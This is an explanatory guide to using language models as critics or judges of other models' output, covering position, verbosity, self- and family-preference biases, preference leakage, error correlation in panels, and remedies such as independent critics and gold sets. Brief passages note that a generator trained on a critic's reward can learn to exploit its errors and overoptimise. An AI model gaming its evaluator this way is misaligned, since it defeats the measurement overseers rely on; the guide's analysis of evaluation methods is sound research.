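# Using a language model as a critic: independence, human validation, fixed versions, held-out critics and blinding

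## What a model critic is and how its scores go wrong

A model critic is a language model that scores, ranks or accepts the output of another model or system, called the generator. Critics are also called judges, graders, evaluators or verifiers, and most papers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Companies use critics to decide which version of a product to release, researchers use them to rank models, and developers use them to reward models during training. Critics make mistakes, some of which can't be removed by collecting more data. Five practices address these mistakes: choosing a critic unrelated to the generator, checking it against human labels, fixing its version, keeping one critic out of all optimisation, and hiding information from the critic that should not affect its verdict.

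### What a critic receives and returns

A program assembles the critic's prompt from the task, one or more answers, and instructions on what to look for. The prompt may also contain a reference answer to compare against, or a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points or levels attached. The critic replies in text, usually with a short explanation followed by a verdict in a fixed format. A small program called a parser then finds the verdict in the reply and turns it into a number or a choice.

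Suppose a customer asks a support system why her refund has not arrived, and the system answers that refunds take five working days. In pointwise scoring, the critic gives that answer a score, say 7 out of 10. In pairwise scoring, it compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one or calls a tie. In rubric scoring, it awards points for each item on a list: two for stating the processing time, one for naming the date by which the money should arrive, and one for promising nothing the company cannot deliver. The answer above earns 2, 0 and 1, for a total of 3 out of 4.

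Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that in pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so 10 systems make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Pointwise scoring avoids this but may miss small differences, and its absolute scores are likely to shift more when the critic model changes. Some leaderboards compromise by comparing every system with one fixed opponent. Arena-Hard, one of the benchmarks that Ayyagari (2026) re-ran in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, does this on 500 prompts.

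Rubrics split a vague question about quality into small ones that a critic can check. They also need a rule for combining the results, and that rule can affect the final score a good deal. In GDP.pdf, a test of document reasoning with 1,275 expert-written criteria, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion that applies to its task. Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models, reports that the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2% of tasks. A critic can still be biased when it uses a rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats picking a score level as a multiple-choice question and finds, across six critics and four datasets, that a level's position in the list affects how often the critic picks it. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria in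 the same prompt, even when the answer stays the same.

Reference answers help most on questions where an answer is either right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to compare two wrong answers to a problem about the price of some books. GPT-4 endorsed a total of $295, although it reached the correct total of $280 when they asked it the question separately. Over 20 judgments on math problems, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem first and then put its solution in the prompt as a reference, it failed 3 times.

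Even the parser can distort a score. In an early trial, Ayyagari's parser failed on about 24% of the replies from one critic, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so he switched to a format that the serving software enforces. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, report a worse case from their own experiment on debates between critics. When the parser failed in the first round, their program recorded a vote for answer A, which made the failure indistinguishable from a preference in the results.

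### Why people use critics, and where

Many important tasks have no single correct answer. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text, which works poorly for a travel blog post or advice. People can judge such answers, but they are slower and more expensive than model critics. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a large comparison of 21 critics, lists prices between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At those prices, reading 10,000 comparisons of 2,000 tokens each costs between $3 and $100.

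*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that human labels are still needed because a critic's bias can't be corrected without them, even though the critic can score an arbitrarily large test set at almost no extra cost. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines still either treat the critic's output as the truth or apply rule-of-thumb corrections.

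The most visible use of model critics is in leaderboards such as MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which rank models by critic scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes GDPval-AA, a set of 220 knowledge-work tasks. A judge panel compares the finished files in pairs, and the results are converted into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

Companies also use critics internally, where the public does not see the scores. Norman and colleagues point to hundreds of documented production deployments. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), of the music service Spotify, studies a gate that uses such scores to decide whether to release a change, drop it, or test it in a live experiment with users. His analysis of the critic's errors applies whether it scores stored tasks before release or real conversations afterwards.

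In training, the critic's judgment becomes the reward. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists learning from AI feedback among the main applications of pairwise scoring, and *CDRRM* (2026) generates rubrics for reward models, whose scores a generator learns to raise. An error by the critic matters more in training than on a leaderboard because the generator can learn to exploit it.

### The study that established the method

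Zheng and colleagues gave the first systematic account of how closely model critics agree with people. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. They then collected about 3,000 votes on six models' answers from 58 labellers, mostly graduate students. They also built Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

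On MT-Bench, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human labellers in 85% of cases, and the labellers agreed with each other in 81%. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. Agreement ranged from about 70% for closely matched pairs of models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The headline figure of "over 80%" averages over many easier choices, so it can overstate how well the critic would agree with people when comparing two similar versions of a product.

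The same paper documents three biases.

- Position bias: the verdict depends on the order of the answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 for 24%. The test was a hard one, because both answers in each pair came from the same model and were sometimes indistinguishable even to people.
- Verbosity bias: the critic favours longer answers. The researchers padded 23 answers by repeating their lists in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, GPT-4 in 9%.
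- Self-enhancement bias, which later work mostly calls self-preference: the critic favours its own answers. Compared with human votes, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers concluded that their data could not settle whether the effect was real.

Their standard pairwise prompt included instructions to ignore order, length and the assistants' names. The critic still showed position bias with that prompt, so a critic needs to be tested for bias even when it has been instructed to be impartial.

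Newer critics have only partly overcome these problems. Norman and colleagues tested 21 critics on the MT-Bench votes and found that 85% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance, of only about 0.48. Position bias persisted in some critics and had almost vanished in others, while answer length hardly correlated with the verdict in any of them. That doesn't show verbosity bias is solved, because a correlation across ordinary answers is a milder test than deliberate padding. Yang and colleagues did use padding, and their verbosity measure was still roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax models, which were among their better critics, compared with 0.547 for the weakest.

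### Random error and systematic error

Random error raises scores on some items and lowers them on others. A critic may give a different verdict when someone runs the same comparison again, or a test may happen to include a few questions that suit one system. These errors tend to cancel out over many items. Systematic error shifts scores in the same direction every time, so adding items doesn't remove it.

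An invented example shows the difference. System B is slightly better than system A: on a 100-point scale, B's answers deserve 72 points on average and A's deserve 70. The critic adds 4 points to every answer from A. Individual scores scatter with a standard deviation of 20, and the errors on the two systems are independent. The true gap, A minus B, is −2, but the critic's scores centre on +2. The standard error of the measured gap is √(20²/n + 20²/n) for n items per system, which gives these typical results:

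| Items per system | Measured gap (A − B) | 95% interval | Contains the true gap of −2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +2 | −3.5 to +7.5 | Yes |
| 1,000 | +2 | +0.2 to +3.8 | No |
| 10,000 | +2 | +1.4 to +2.6 | No |

With 10,000 items, the wrong system scores higher with a narrow margin of error, which is more misleading than the inconclusive result from 100 items.

If the critic had added 4 points to both systems, the comparison would have come out right. Error that differs between the systems damages a comparison, even when the difference is small. Schultzberg works through a case with pass-or-fail verdicts, in which a new version of a support agent raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%. The critic accepts 90% of good replies and wrongly accepts 5% of bad ones. If those rates hold for both versions, the measured improvement is 1.7 points instead of 2. If the critic accepts only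 87% of the new version's good replies, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar, the pass rates are 58.55% for the old version and 58.30% for the new, so a real gain of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25.

Real benchmarks show errors of this size. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer MT-Bench and score one another. With one critic and one answer per question, the variance of a model's average score is

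(question variance + generation variance + residual variance) / n + critic variance

where n is the number of questions, generation variance comes from a model answering the same question differently on different runs, and critic variance measures how far the five critics differ in strictness towards that model. Only the first part shrinks with n. For answers from GPT-5.2, their estimates put the first part at about 0.016 with 80 questions and the second at 0.339. Going to 10,000 questions would cut the first to about 0.0001 and leave the second where it was.

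These differences in strictness change rankings. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, gave itself 8.02 out of 10, which tied it for first place. GPT-5.2 gave it 6.09 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 5.99, and both ranked it last. When Zhu and colleagues drew one critic at random to do all the scoring, its top-ranked model differed from the panel's in 51% of resamples. The panel's average is only a reference point, since it still contains any bias that all five critics share.

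Ayyagari separated the two kinds of error on a working leaderboard by running each critic ten times on the same answers. His main critic, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a flip rate (the share of verdicts that change on a re-run) of 4.9% on Arena-Hard, yet the same models filled the top places every time. Of 15 expected orderings between pairs of models, 12 held in every re-run of that critic, but only 8 held across all the critics that scored them. Random error affected the rankings of two noisier critics more, changing their own top three or top five in roughly half of the pairs of re-runs.

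Consistent scores across repeated runs are weak evidence that a critic is right. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had test-retest reliability of at least 0.95, but they also had the two strongest position biases of the 21 critics.

### Which practice answers which question

Someone deciding whether to trust a critic's score can ask five questions, each about a different source of systematic error with its own remedy.

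| Question | What can go wrong | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Is the critic related to the generator? | The critic favours its own answers, or those of its model family (models from one developer that share a lineage, training data or training methods). | Choose a critic from an unrelated family. |
| Is it right? | Its verdicts differ from those of competent people, perhaps more for one system than for another. | Measure it on a gold set, a collection of items with trusted human labels. |
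| Is it the same critic as last month? | The provider updates the model or a colleague edits the prompt, and scores move although the answers have not changed. | Pin the version: one model snapshot, one prompt, one set of decoding settings. Score a small anchor set repeatedly to detect changes, and re-score old outputs after any change. |
| Has anyone optimised against it? | Training or selection raises the critic's score beyond the point where quality follows, which is overoptimisation. | Keep a held-out critic whose scores never steer the work. |
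| What can it see that it should not? | The author's name, the order of the answers or their length sways the verdict. | Blind the critic: withhold the information or cancel its effect. |

A critic that passes one test of reliability can still fail another. In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with human labellers about as often as they agreed with each other, yet it changed its verdict on a third of pairs of nearly identical answers when their order changed. A critic from an unrelated model family can still be wrong about medicine, and a critic fixed to one version keeps making the same errors.

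Even precise scores can be of little use if the critic's instructions don't describe what the decision depends on. Schultzberg tested a deliberate mismatch by having GPT-4o-mini rate how clearly news headlines told readers what they would get, then comparing the ratings with clicks in 183 past experiments. The ratings had an estimated reliability of 0.93, but differences in rated clarity explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. His rule for releasing a change based on the critic's ratings alone would have required an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline went to a live test.

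## Choosing a critic unrelated to the model it judges

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found signs that GPT-4 favoured its own answers but had too little data to be sure. Later studies have found this self-preference in many critics, and have also found family preference, where a critic favours answers from models in its own family. The obvious ways of measuring these biases can exaggerate them several times over. Someone choosing a critic therefore needs to know whether it is related to the models it will judge, and how much the relationship matters.

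### Degrees of relatedness

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways two models can be related. They may be the same model, they may belong to the same family, or one may descend from the other because a developer fine-tuned it from the other's weights or trained it on the other's outputs.

A critic can also be related to the model it judges through training data. Suppose a company trains a support agent on answers written by GPT-4o, then asks GPT-4o to score the agent. The two models may come from different developers, but the agent has learned to write like its critic. Most developers don't disclose their training data, so outsiders often can't see such links, and in practice "unrelated" means that no link is known. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, add that most models are probably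 related to some degree through shared data, and that there is no settled way to measure how closely.

### Why a raw win rate cannot prove bias

The best-known study of self-preference, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), found that a model's preference for its own news summaries correlated with its ability to recognise them. Early studies like this one measured self-preference by how often a critic chose its own output. But when a strong model compares its answers with a weaker model's, it should choose its own most of the time, because they are usually better.

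A model can score its own answers higher than another model does without being biased towards them. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct both judged Qwen's answers against Llama's. Qwen's judgments gave Qwen a win rate of 52.3%, while Llama's gave it 50.0%. A majority vote of three other models gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen had, if anything, underrated its own answers.

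Their remedy is to subtract that outside verdict. Let δ be the difference in quality between the critic's own answer and its opponent's, and b the critic's bias towards itself. The critic chooses its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number into a probability. An unbiased critic would choose it with probability σ(δ). The DBG score, short for the difference between the biased and the gold judge, is the average of

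σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

over all questions. The same bias can produce very different scores. With b = 0.5 and two equally good answers, the win rate rises from 50% to 62.2%, a DBG score of 12.2 points. If the critic's own answers are far better (δ = 3), it rises only from 95.3% to 97.1%. A low score may therefore mean that the match was lopsided.

Against the same opponent, Qwen2.5 models scored 41.7% at 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1% at 14 billion. The large difference is convincing, but 2.1% is hard to distinguish from zero because a win rate near 50% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points, although using the same questions for both verdicts reduces the error in the difference. The gold verdicts also come from models, and they matched the human choice on 74 of the 100 questions checked.

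A regression can make this kind of adjustment for many critics and generators at once. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) take this route in *Play Favorites*, using third-party labels to account for quality. In outline,

score = answer quality + critic's leniency + self term + family term + random error

The self term applies when the critic wrote the answer, and the family term applies when another model from the same family did. The study found both self-bias and family bias, but averaging the self term across critics can hide bias in individual critics. When Pombal and colleagues fitted a similar statistical model to medical evaluations, the average self term was indistinguishable from zero because critics that overrated their own answers offset those that underrated theirs. Self-bias should therefore be estimated separately for each critic.

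### Questions that the critic itself gets wrong

Mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions don't need a gold critic, because a program can check the answers. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) used such tasks in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* and looked only at cases where the critic's own answer was objectively worse. Critics still chose their own answers in many of those cases, and larger models were more likely to do so.

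That seems to contradict the finding that larger Qwen models are less biased, but the two studies measured different quantities. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, show how they fit together:

overall bias = (share of questions lost × rate of choosing its own worse answer) − (share won × rate of rejecting its own better answer)

Suppose a large model wins 90% of questions, chooses its own answer in half of the cases it lost, and rejects it in 5% of the cases it won. Its overall bias is 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.05, or half a percentage point. A small model that wins 40% of questions, chooses its own answer in 40% of its losses, and rejects it in 20% of its wins has a bias of 16 points. The large model chooses its own answer in a higher share of its losses, but its overall bias is smaller because it loses far less often.

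Even the verifiable cases contain a trap. A question that the critic answered wrongly is usually one that it finds hard, and a critic that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. It might choose any plausible wrong answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore add a control. For each question where the critic's answer loses to a reference answer, they find another model whose answer also loses to that reference. The critic compares each losing answer with the reference, and the measure of self-preference is

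P(critic chooses its own losing answer) − P(critic chooses the other model's losing answer)

When four earlier sets of experiments, covering 37,448 queries, were re-run with the control, only 51% of the original findings stayed statistically significant. The control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, but the correction was uneven.

| Critic | Task | Chooses its own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer |
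|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open questions (AlpacaEval) | 39.1% | +6.8 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The summaries come from the re-run of the 2024 study by Panickssery and her colleagues. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo each judged two collections of summaries, and all four differences were between −17.8 and −22.8 points, so no self-preference remained. These results call for some caution because the gold labels came from GPT-5.2, which belongs to the same model family as both critics. If GPT-5.2 favors its family's summaries, it would label a GPT summary the loser only when it was clearly worse, which would push these differences below zero.

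The remaining bias is concentrated in strong models, which people tend to choose as critics. On the multiple-choice questions, seven of 11 critics kept a significant excess. Among Qwen2.5 models, it grew from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion, though the last figure is based on 50 questions. The control is also a weak test of family preference, because its matching rule depends on whether the other model lost. That model may be a relative of the critic, in which case any family preference cancels out when the difference is taken.

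### How strong the bias is in newer critics

Pombal and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as both critics and generators. The critics used rubrics, judging one criterion at a time. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was a test that the program should pass, so the correct verdict was known. They measured how often a critic said a program had passed a test when the program had failed it, then divided the critic's error rate on its own programs by its average error rate on unrelated models' programs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

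GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failures and 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of about 20. Its ratio for GPT-oss-120B, a related open-weight OpenAI model, was about 12. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78 for its own failures, and several Gemma and Qwen models had ratios close to 1.

GPT-5 failed few tests, so even with a ratio of 20, its mistaken passes raise its own score by only about 2 percentage points. They raise an average unrelated model's score by less than half a point. That difference could still decide a close ranking.

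Hard questions don't account for the result either. On tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program (95% interval 3.1 to 12.8). This comparison is similar to the control that removed much of the bias in older models.

On IFEval, where the criteria are simple rules such as "no commas", only two of the 12 critics had ratios clearly above 1. On HealthBench, which scores medical conversations against criteria written by people, GPT-5 favored itself over other models by 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B favored itself by 10.9. The two Llama 4 models judged their own failures more harshly than other models' failures, so subtracting the same amount from every critic's score for itself would not correct them all.

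HealthBench has no ground truth that a program can check, so the reference was a majority vote of five models, one from each family tested. Because the vote includes a model from the critic's own family, it can share some of the bias it is meant to reveal. When the researchers rebuilt the reference without that family, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

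On IFEval, self-preference was considerably stronger in pairwise comparisons than in rubric or direct scoring, although the researchers left GPT-5 and Claude out of that test to save money.

### Separating family preference from quality

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, isolated family preference with a crossed panel, in which every critic judged every pair of generators. They used four families of downloadable models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. With 194 prompts, six pairings, both answer orders and four critics, they collected 9,312 judgments. No critic judged its own answers.

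In each comparison the critic divides one unit of support between two answers, and the results from the two orders are averaged. The average support from critic family j for generator family c is then

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

where b_c is the general strength of the generator family and γ_jc is the extra support that this critic gives it. The natural test of bias compares a critic's support for its own family with its support for the other three. That difference equals 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff) for family f, so it rises with the family's strength even when there is no favouritism. The corrected test holds the generator family fixed and compares its own critic with the other three critics. Strength cancels, leaving 4/3 × γ_ff.

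| Family | Support from its own critic | Average support from other critics | Corrected lift | Natural test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

The natural test makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi impartial, although both have the same lift. Across the four families, the test's results have a 0.95 correlation with the generators' strength. The corrected lifts average 6.7 percentage points and range from 3.4 to 8.4. Controlling for answer length and estimated quality changed them little. Adding human verdicts as a control on a smaller set of comparisons didn't reduce the effect either, although the two annotators agreed on only 66.5% of items.

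The average probably understates the preference, because the researchers scored a comparison as a tie if swapping the order of the answers changed the winner. This happened in more than half of the comparisons. But these are older models answering open-ended English prompts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current critics.

### When the critic taught the generator

Li and colleagues use the term "preference leakage" for the bias that reaches a generator through its training data. They had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two student models on each teacher's answers. They then used the teachers as critics to compare the students.

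Their leakage score measures how far the win rate a critic gives its own student exceeds the average of both critics' win rates for that student, as a proportion of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 10/50, or 20%. The researchers average this figure over the two students. For an evenly matched pair, a score of 23.6% would mean win rates of about 62% and 38%.

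The following results are for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, with critics at increasing distance from the teachers.

| Relation between critic and teacher | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the critic's answers, same prompts reused | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Teacher trained on the critic's answers, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
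| Same family and series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, for example) | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, the critic's habits passed through an intermediate model and reached the next student with almost no loss. The drop in the last row is harder to interpret because the critics there were also older and weaker.

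Leakage rose with the share of the training data that came from a teacher's answers, with no threshold below which it disappeared. It also depended on how the student learned. Leakage was 23.6% when the student trained on the teacher's written answers, 5.2% when it trained on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers, and −2.7% when the teacher's answers were placed in the prompt as examples.

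GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage when compared with each other. This doesn't establish that either is a suitable critic, because the score measures disagreement between the two, and a preference they share wouldn't show up in it.

Evidence from public leaderboards is weaker. AlpacaEval 2.0 used a GPT-4 critic. It ranked three Vicuna models, which Li and colleagues count as GPT-4's students, an average of 1.33 places higher than a leaderboard based on human votes did. Three models are too few to show that leakage caused the difference.

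### What the critic may be responding to

One explanation for self-preference is that critics recognise their own writing. Pombal and colleagues asked nine downloadable critics whether they had written each output. On code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the critic recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. But recognition can't fully explain the preference, because critics also favour students whose work they fail to recognise. When Li and colleagues showed critics one answer at a time and asked whether their student had written it, accuracy was between 41% and 53%. The answers did contain identifying traces, since a small classifier trained for the purpose matched them to the right one of three students 82.4% of the time.

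Familiarity may also explain why critics favor answers from their own model family. Text is familiar in this sense when it has low perplexity, meaning it is easy for the model to predict. Awuni and colleagues found that critics gave the tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability, on a geometric average, of those in other families' answers. Controlling for this difference in their regression shrank the family coefficient by 61%. This doesn't show that familiarity causes the preference, because good writing may also be easier to predict. Pombal and colleagues found less support for this explanation, because the self-preference ratio on code was still 1.48 among the outputs most predictable to the critics.

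Both explanations may reflect habits learned from shared data. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers while keeping their meaning. Leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting neutralised style, and to 9.8% when it removed formatting. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same conversations. The Llama model's DBG score fell from 10.5% to 2.1% and the Qwen model's from 2.1% to 1.1%, as expected if the two models had begun to write and judge more alike.

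Withholding the author's name is not enough to prevent self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found it even though their rubric prompts contained no author's name.

### How to check lineage

The check takes little time when developers document their models, and it should come before anyone looks at the scores.

1. Write down the generator's developer, base model and earlier versions. Find out which models wrote its training answers and which supplied preference labels. Written answers deserve the most attention, since they caused the most leakage.
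2. Do the same for each candidate critic, and for any model that helped produce the gold labels.
3. Exclude the generator itself, its ancestors and descendants, and other models in its family. When comparing several systems, choose a critic unrelated to all of them. Record undisclosed training data as "unknown" rather than treating it as proof of independence.
4. If the critic's software exposes token probabilities, compare them across the systems' answers. A large advantage for one system is a reason to look for a missing link.
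5. If no unrelated critic is good enough to use alone, have one score the same items as the related critic, and report the gap between them.

The last step is to compare differences between systems rather than raw scores. In an invented example, a related critic gives system A 74 points and system B 70, while an unrelated critic gives them 66 and 67. The related critic puts A ahead by 4 points and the unrelated one puts it behind by 1, so their estimates of A's lead differ by 5 points. Subtracting one system's score from the other's removes each critic's general leniency. The evaluator should report both results, with an interval obtained by resampling the items.

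The gap doesn't show which critic is right, because the unrelated one may be less competent, and even unrelated models can share errors. Here the two critics disagree about the winner, so people need to label a sample of the disputed items before anyone claims that A is better.

A critic from the same family as both candidates may still favor one of them, so its bias won't necessarily cancel out. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points above baseline and GPT-oss-120B 1.5 points below. A company that uses its newest model to compare that model with an older one could run into the same problem.

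Telling the critic to be fair is a poor substitute for these steps. Li and colleagues tried several remedies on human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose the student's answer than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points without any remedy, 18.3 with a debiasing prompt and 15.6 when the critic reasoned step by step. Adjusting the scores with a held-out set reduced it to 7.3.

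More reasoning can increase a model's self-preference. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its default reasoning effort to the highest setting. Its accuracy improved from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.63.

### What independence costs

The most accurate critic available may be related to the model it judges. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was the most accurate of the 12 critics, at 97%, but also the most biased towards itself. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate GPT-5 instead would lower accuracy by only 2 points. A team that can use only downloadable models would lose more accuracy when evaluating GPT-oss-120B. That model was 91% accurate as a critic, while the best unrelated downloadable model tested was about 79% accurate.

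The weaker critic can still be the better choice for a comparison. If its error rates are the same for both systems, it shrinks the real difference between them but doesn't reverse it. With pass-or-fail verdicts,

measured difference = real difference × (share of good answers accepted − share of bad answers accepted)

In Schultzberg's example, a real gain of 2 points appeared as 1.7. A critic that accepts 75% of good answers and 25% of bad ones would show the same gain as 1 point. That critic would need roughly three times as many items as Schultzberg's for the same statistical certainty, which is affordable when critics are cheap to run. The formula doesn't apply when GPT-5 judges its own code, because its error rates differ between the systems it compares.

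The exclusion applies only to comparisons that involve a model related to the critic, so a team can still use its best critic for others. When judging failed tests from models unrelated to them, GPT-5 wrongly passed 1.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed 16.6%. GPT-5 would therefore be the better of the two for comparing a Gemma program with a Llama program.

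## When several critics make the same mistakes

Two critics can be unrelated by lineage, which describes how developers built the models, and still misjudge the same answers. Their errors are statistically independent if learning that one critic misjudged an item makes it no more likely that the other did too. Majority voting improves a panel's accuracy a lot when errors are independent, but very little when the critics share them.

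### What a majority vote assumes

Suppose five critics each give the right verdict 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

so voting raises accuracy from 80% to 94.2%.

Now suppose the errors have a correlation ρ of 0.7, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the critics always fail on the same items. Yang and colleagues handle this case with a beta-binomial model. Each item has its own probability q that a critic judges it correctly, and q varies between items according to a beta distribution with parameters α and β:

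s = 1/ρ − 1 = 0.4286

α = 0.8 × s = 0.3429

β = 0.2 × s = 0.0857

The average of q is still 0.8. But because α and β are so small, q is close to 1 for most items and close to 0 for most of the rest, so the critics tend to succeed or fail together. The probability that exactly k of K critics are right is

C(K, k) × B(α + k, β + K − k) / B(α, β)

where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k critics from K, and B is the beta function, which any statistics package can compute. For five critics, the two assumptions give these results:

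| Critics that are right | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.8% | 69.4% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 4.5% |
| 0 | 0.03% | 10.8% |
| Majority right | 94.2% | 80.7% |

With correlated errors, the vote gains less than a point over a single critic. Unanimous verdicts are also much less reliable, since 13.5% of those shared by all five critics are wrong, compared with 0.1% if the critics' errors were independent.

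Adding critics to a panel doesn't correct the mistakes they share. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as such a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of items on which each member is more likely to be wrong than right. Here that share is 19.1%, so even a panel of unlimited size would be right only 80.9% of the time.

A common summary is the effective number of votes,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which can never exceed 1/ρ. Five critics with a correlation of 0.7 are worth 1.3 independent votes. The figure describes how much averaging reduces random variation, and it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

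### Asking one critic several times

Yang and colleagues tested eight critics: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four releases of MiniMax's M2 series. They used 419 deliberately tricky comparisons from LLMBar, 894 comparisons from PandaLM, 1,997 from Chatbot Arena, and 200 answers to technical questions, graded on three levels. They probed the critics with reversed orders and padded answers, and also built juries by sampling the same critic several times, with enough randomness for its verdicts to vary.

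On LLMBar, the error correlation between repeated votes was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because that critic was wrong more often than right, five votes with independent errors would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%.

Across these juries, the independence formula missed the observed accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM. The beta-binomial model missed by 0.8 and 0.4 points. Its fit is close partly because the researchers estimated the correlation from the same votes.

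Juries of critics from different model families, all given the same prompt, were also less accurate than they would have been if the critics had made independent errors, so mixing families did not make their errors fully independent.

Letting critics debate changed the verdicts more. Qwen3 4B gained 24.3 points when paired with GLM-5.1, a stronger model from another developer, and the pair scored 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% by itself, so the debate did no better than the stronger critic alone. The gain is also hard to interpret because unreadable first-round replies counted as votes for answer A.

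### Critics from different developers

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine critics from seven model families on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. For each item, the critics judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made the nine critics equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. Independent critics with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

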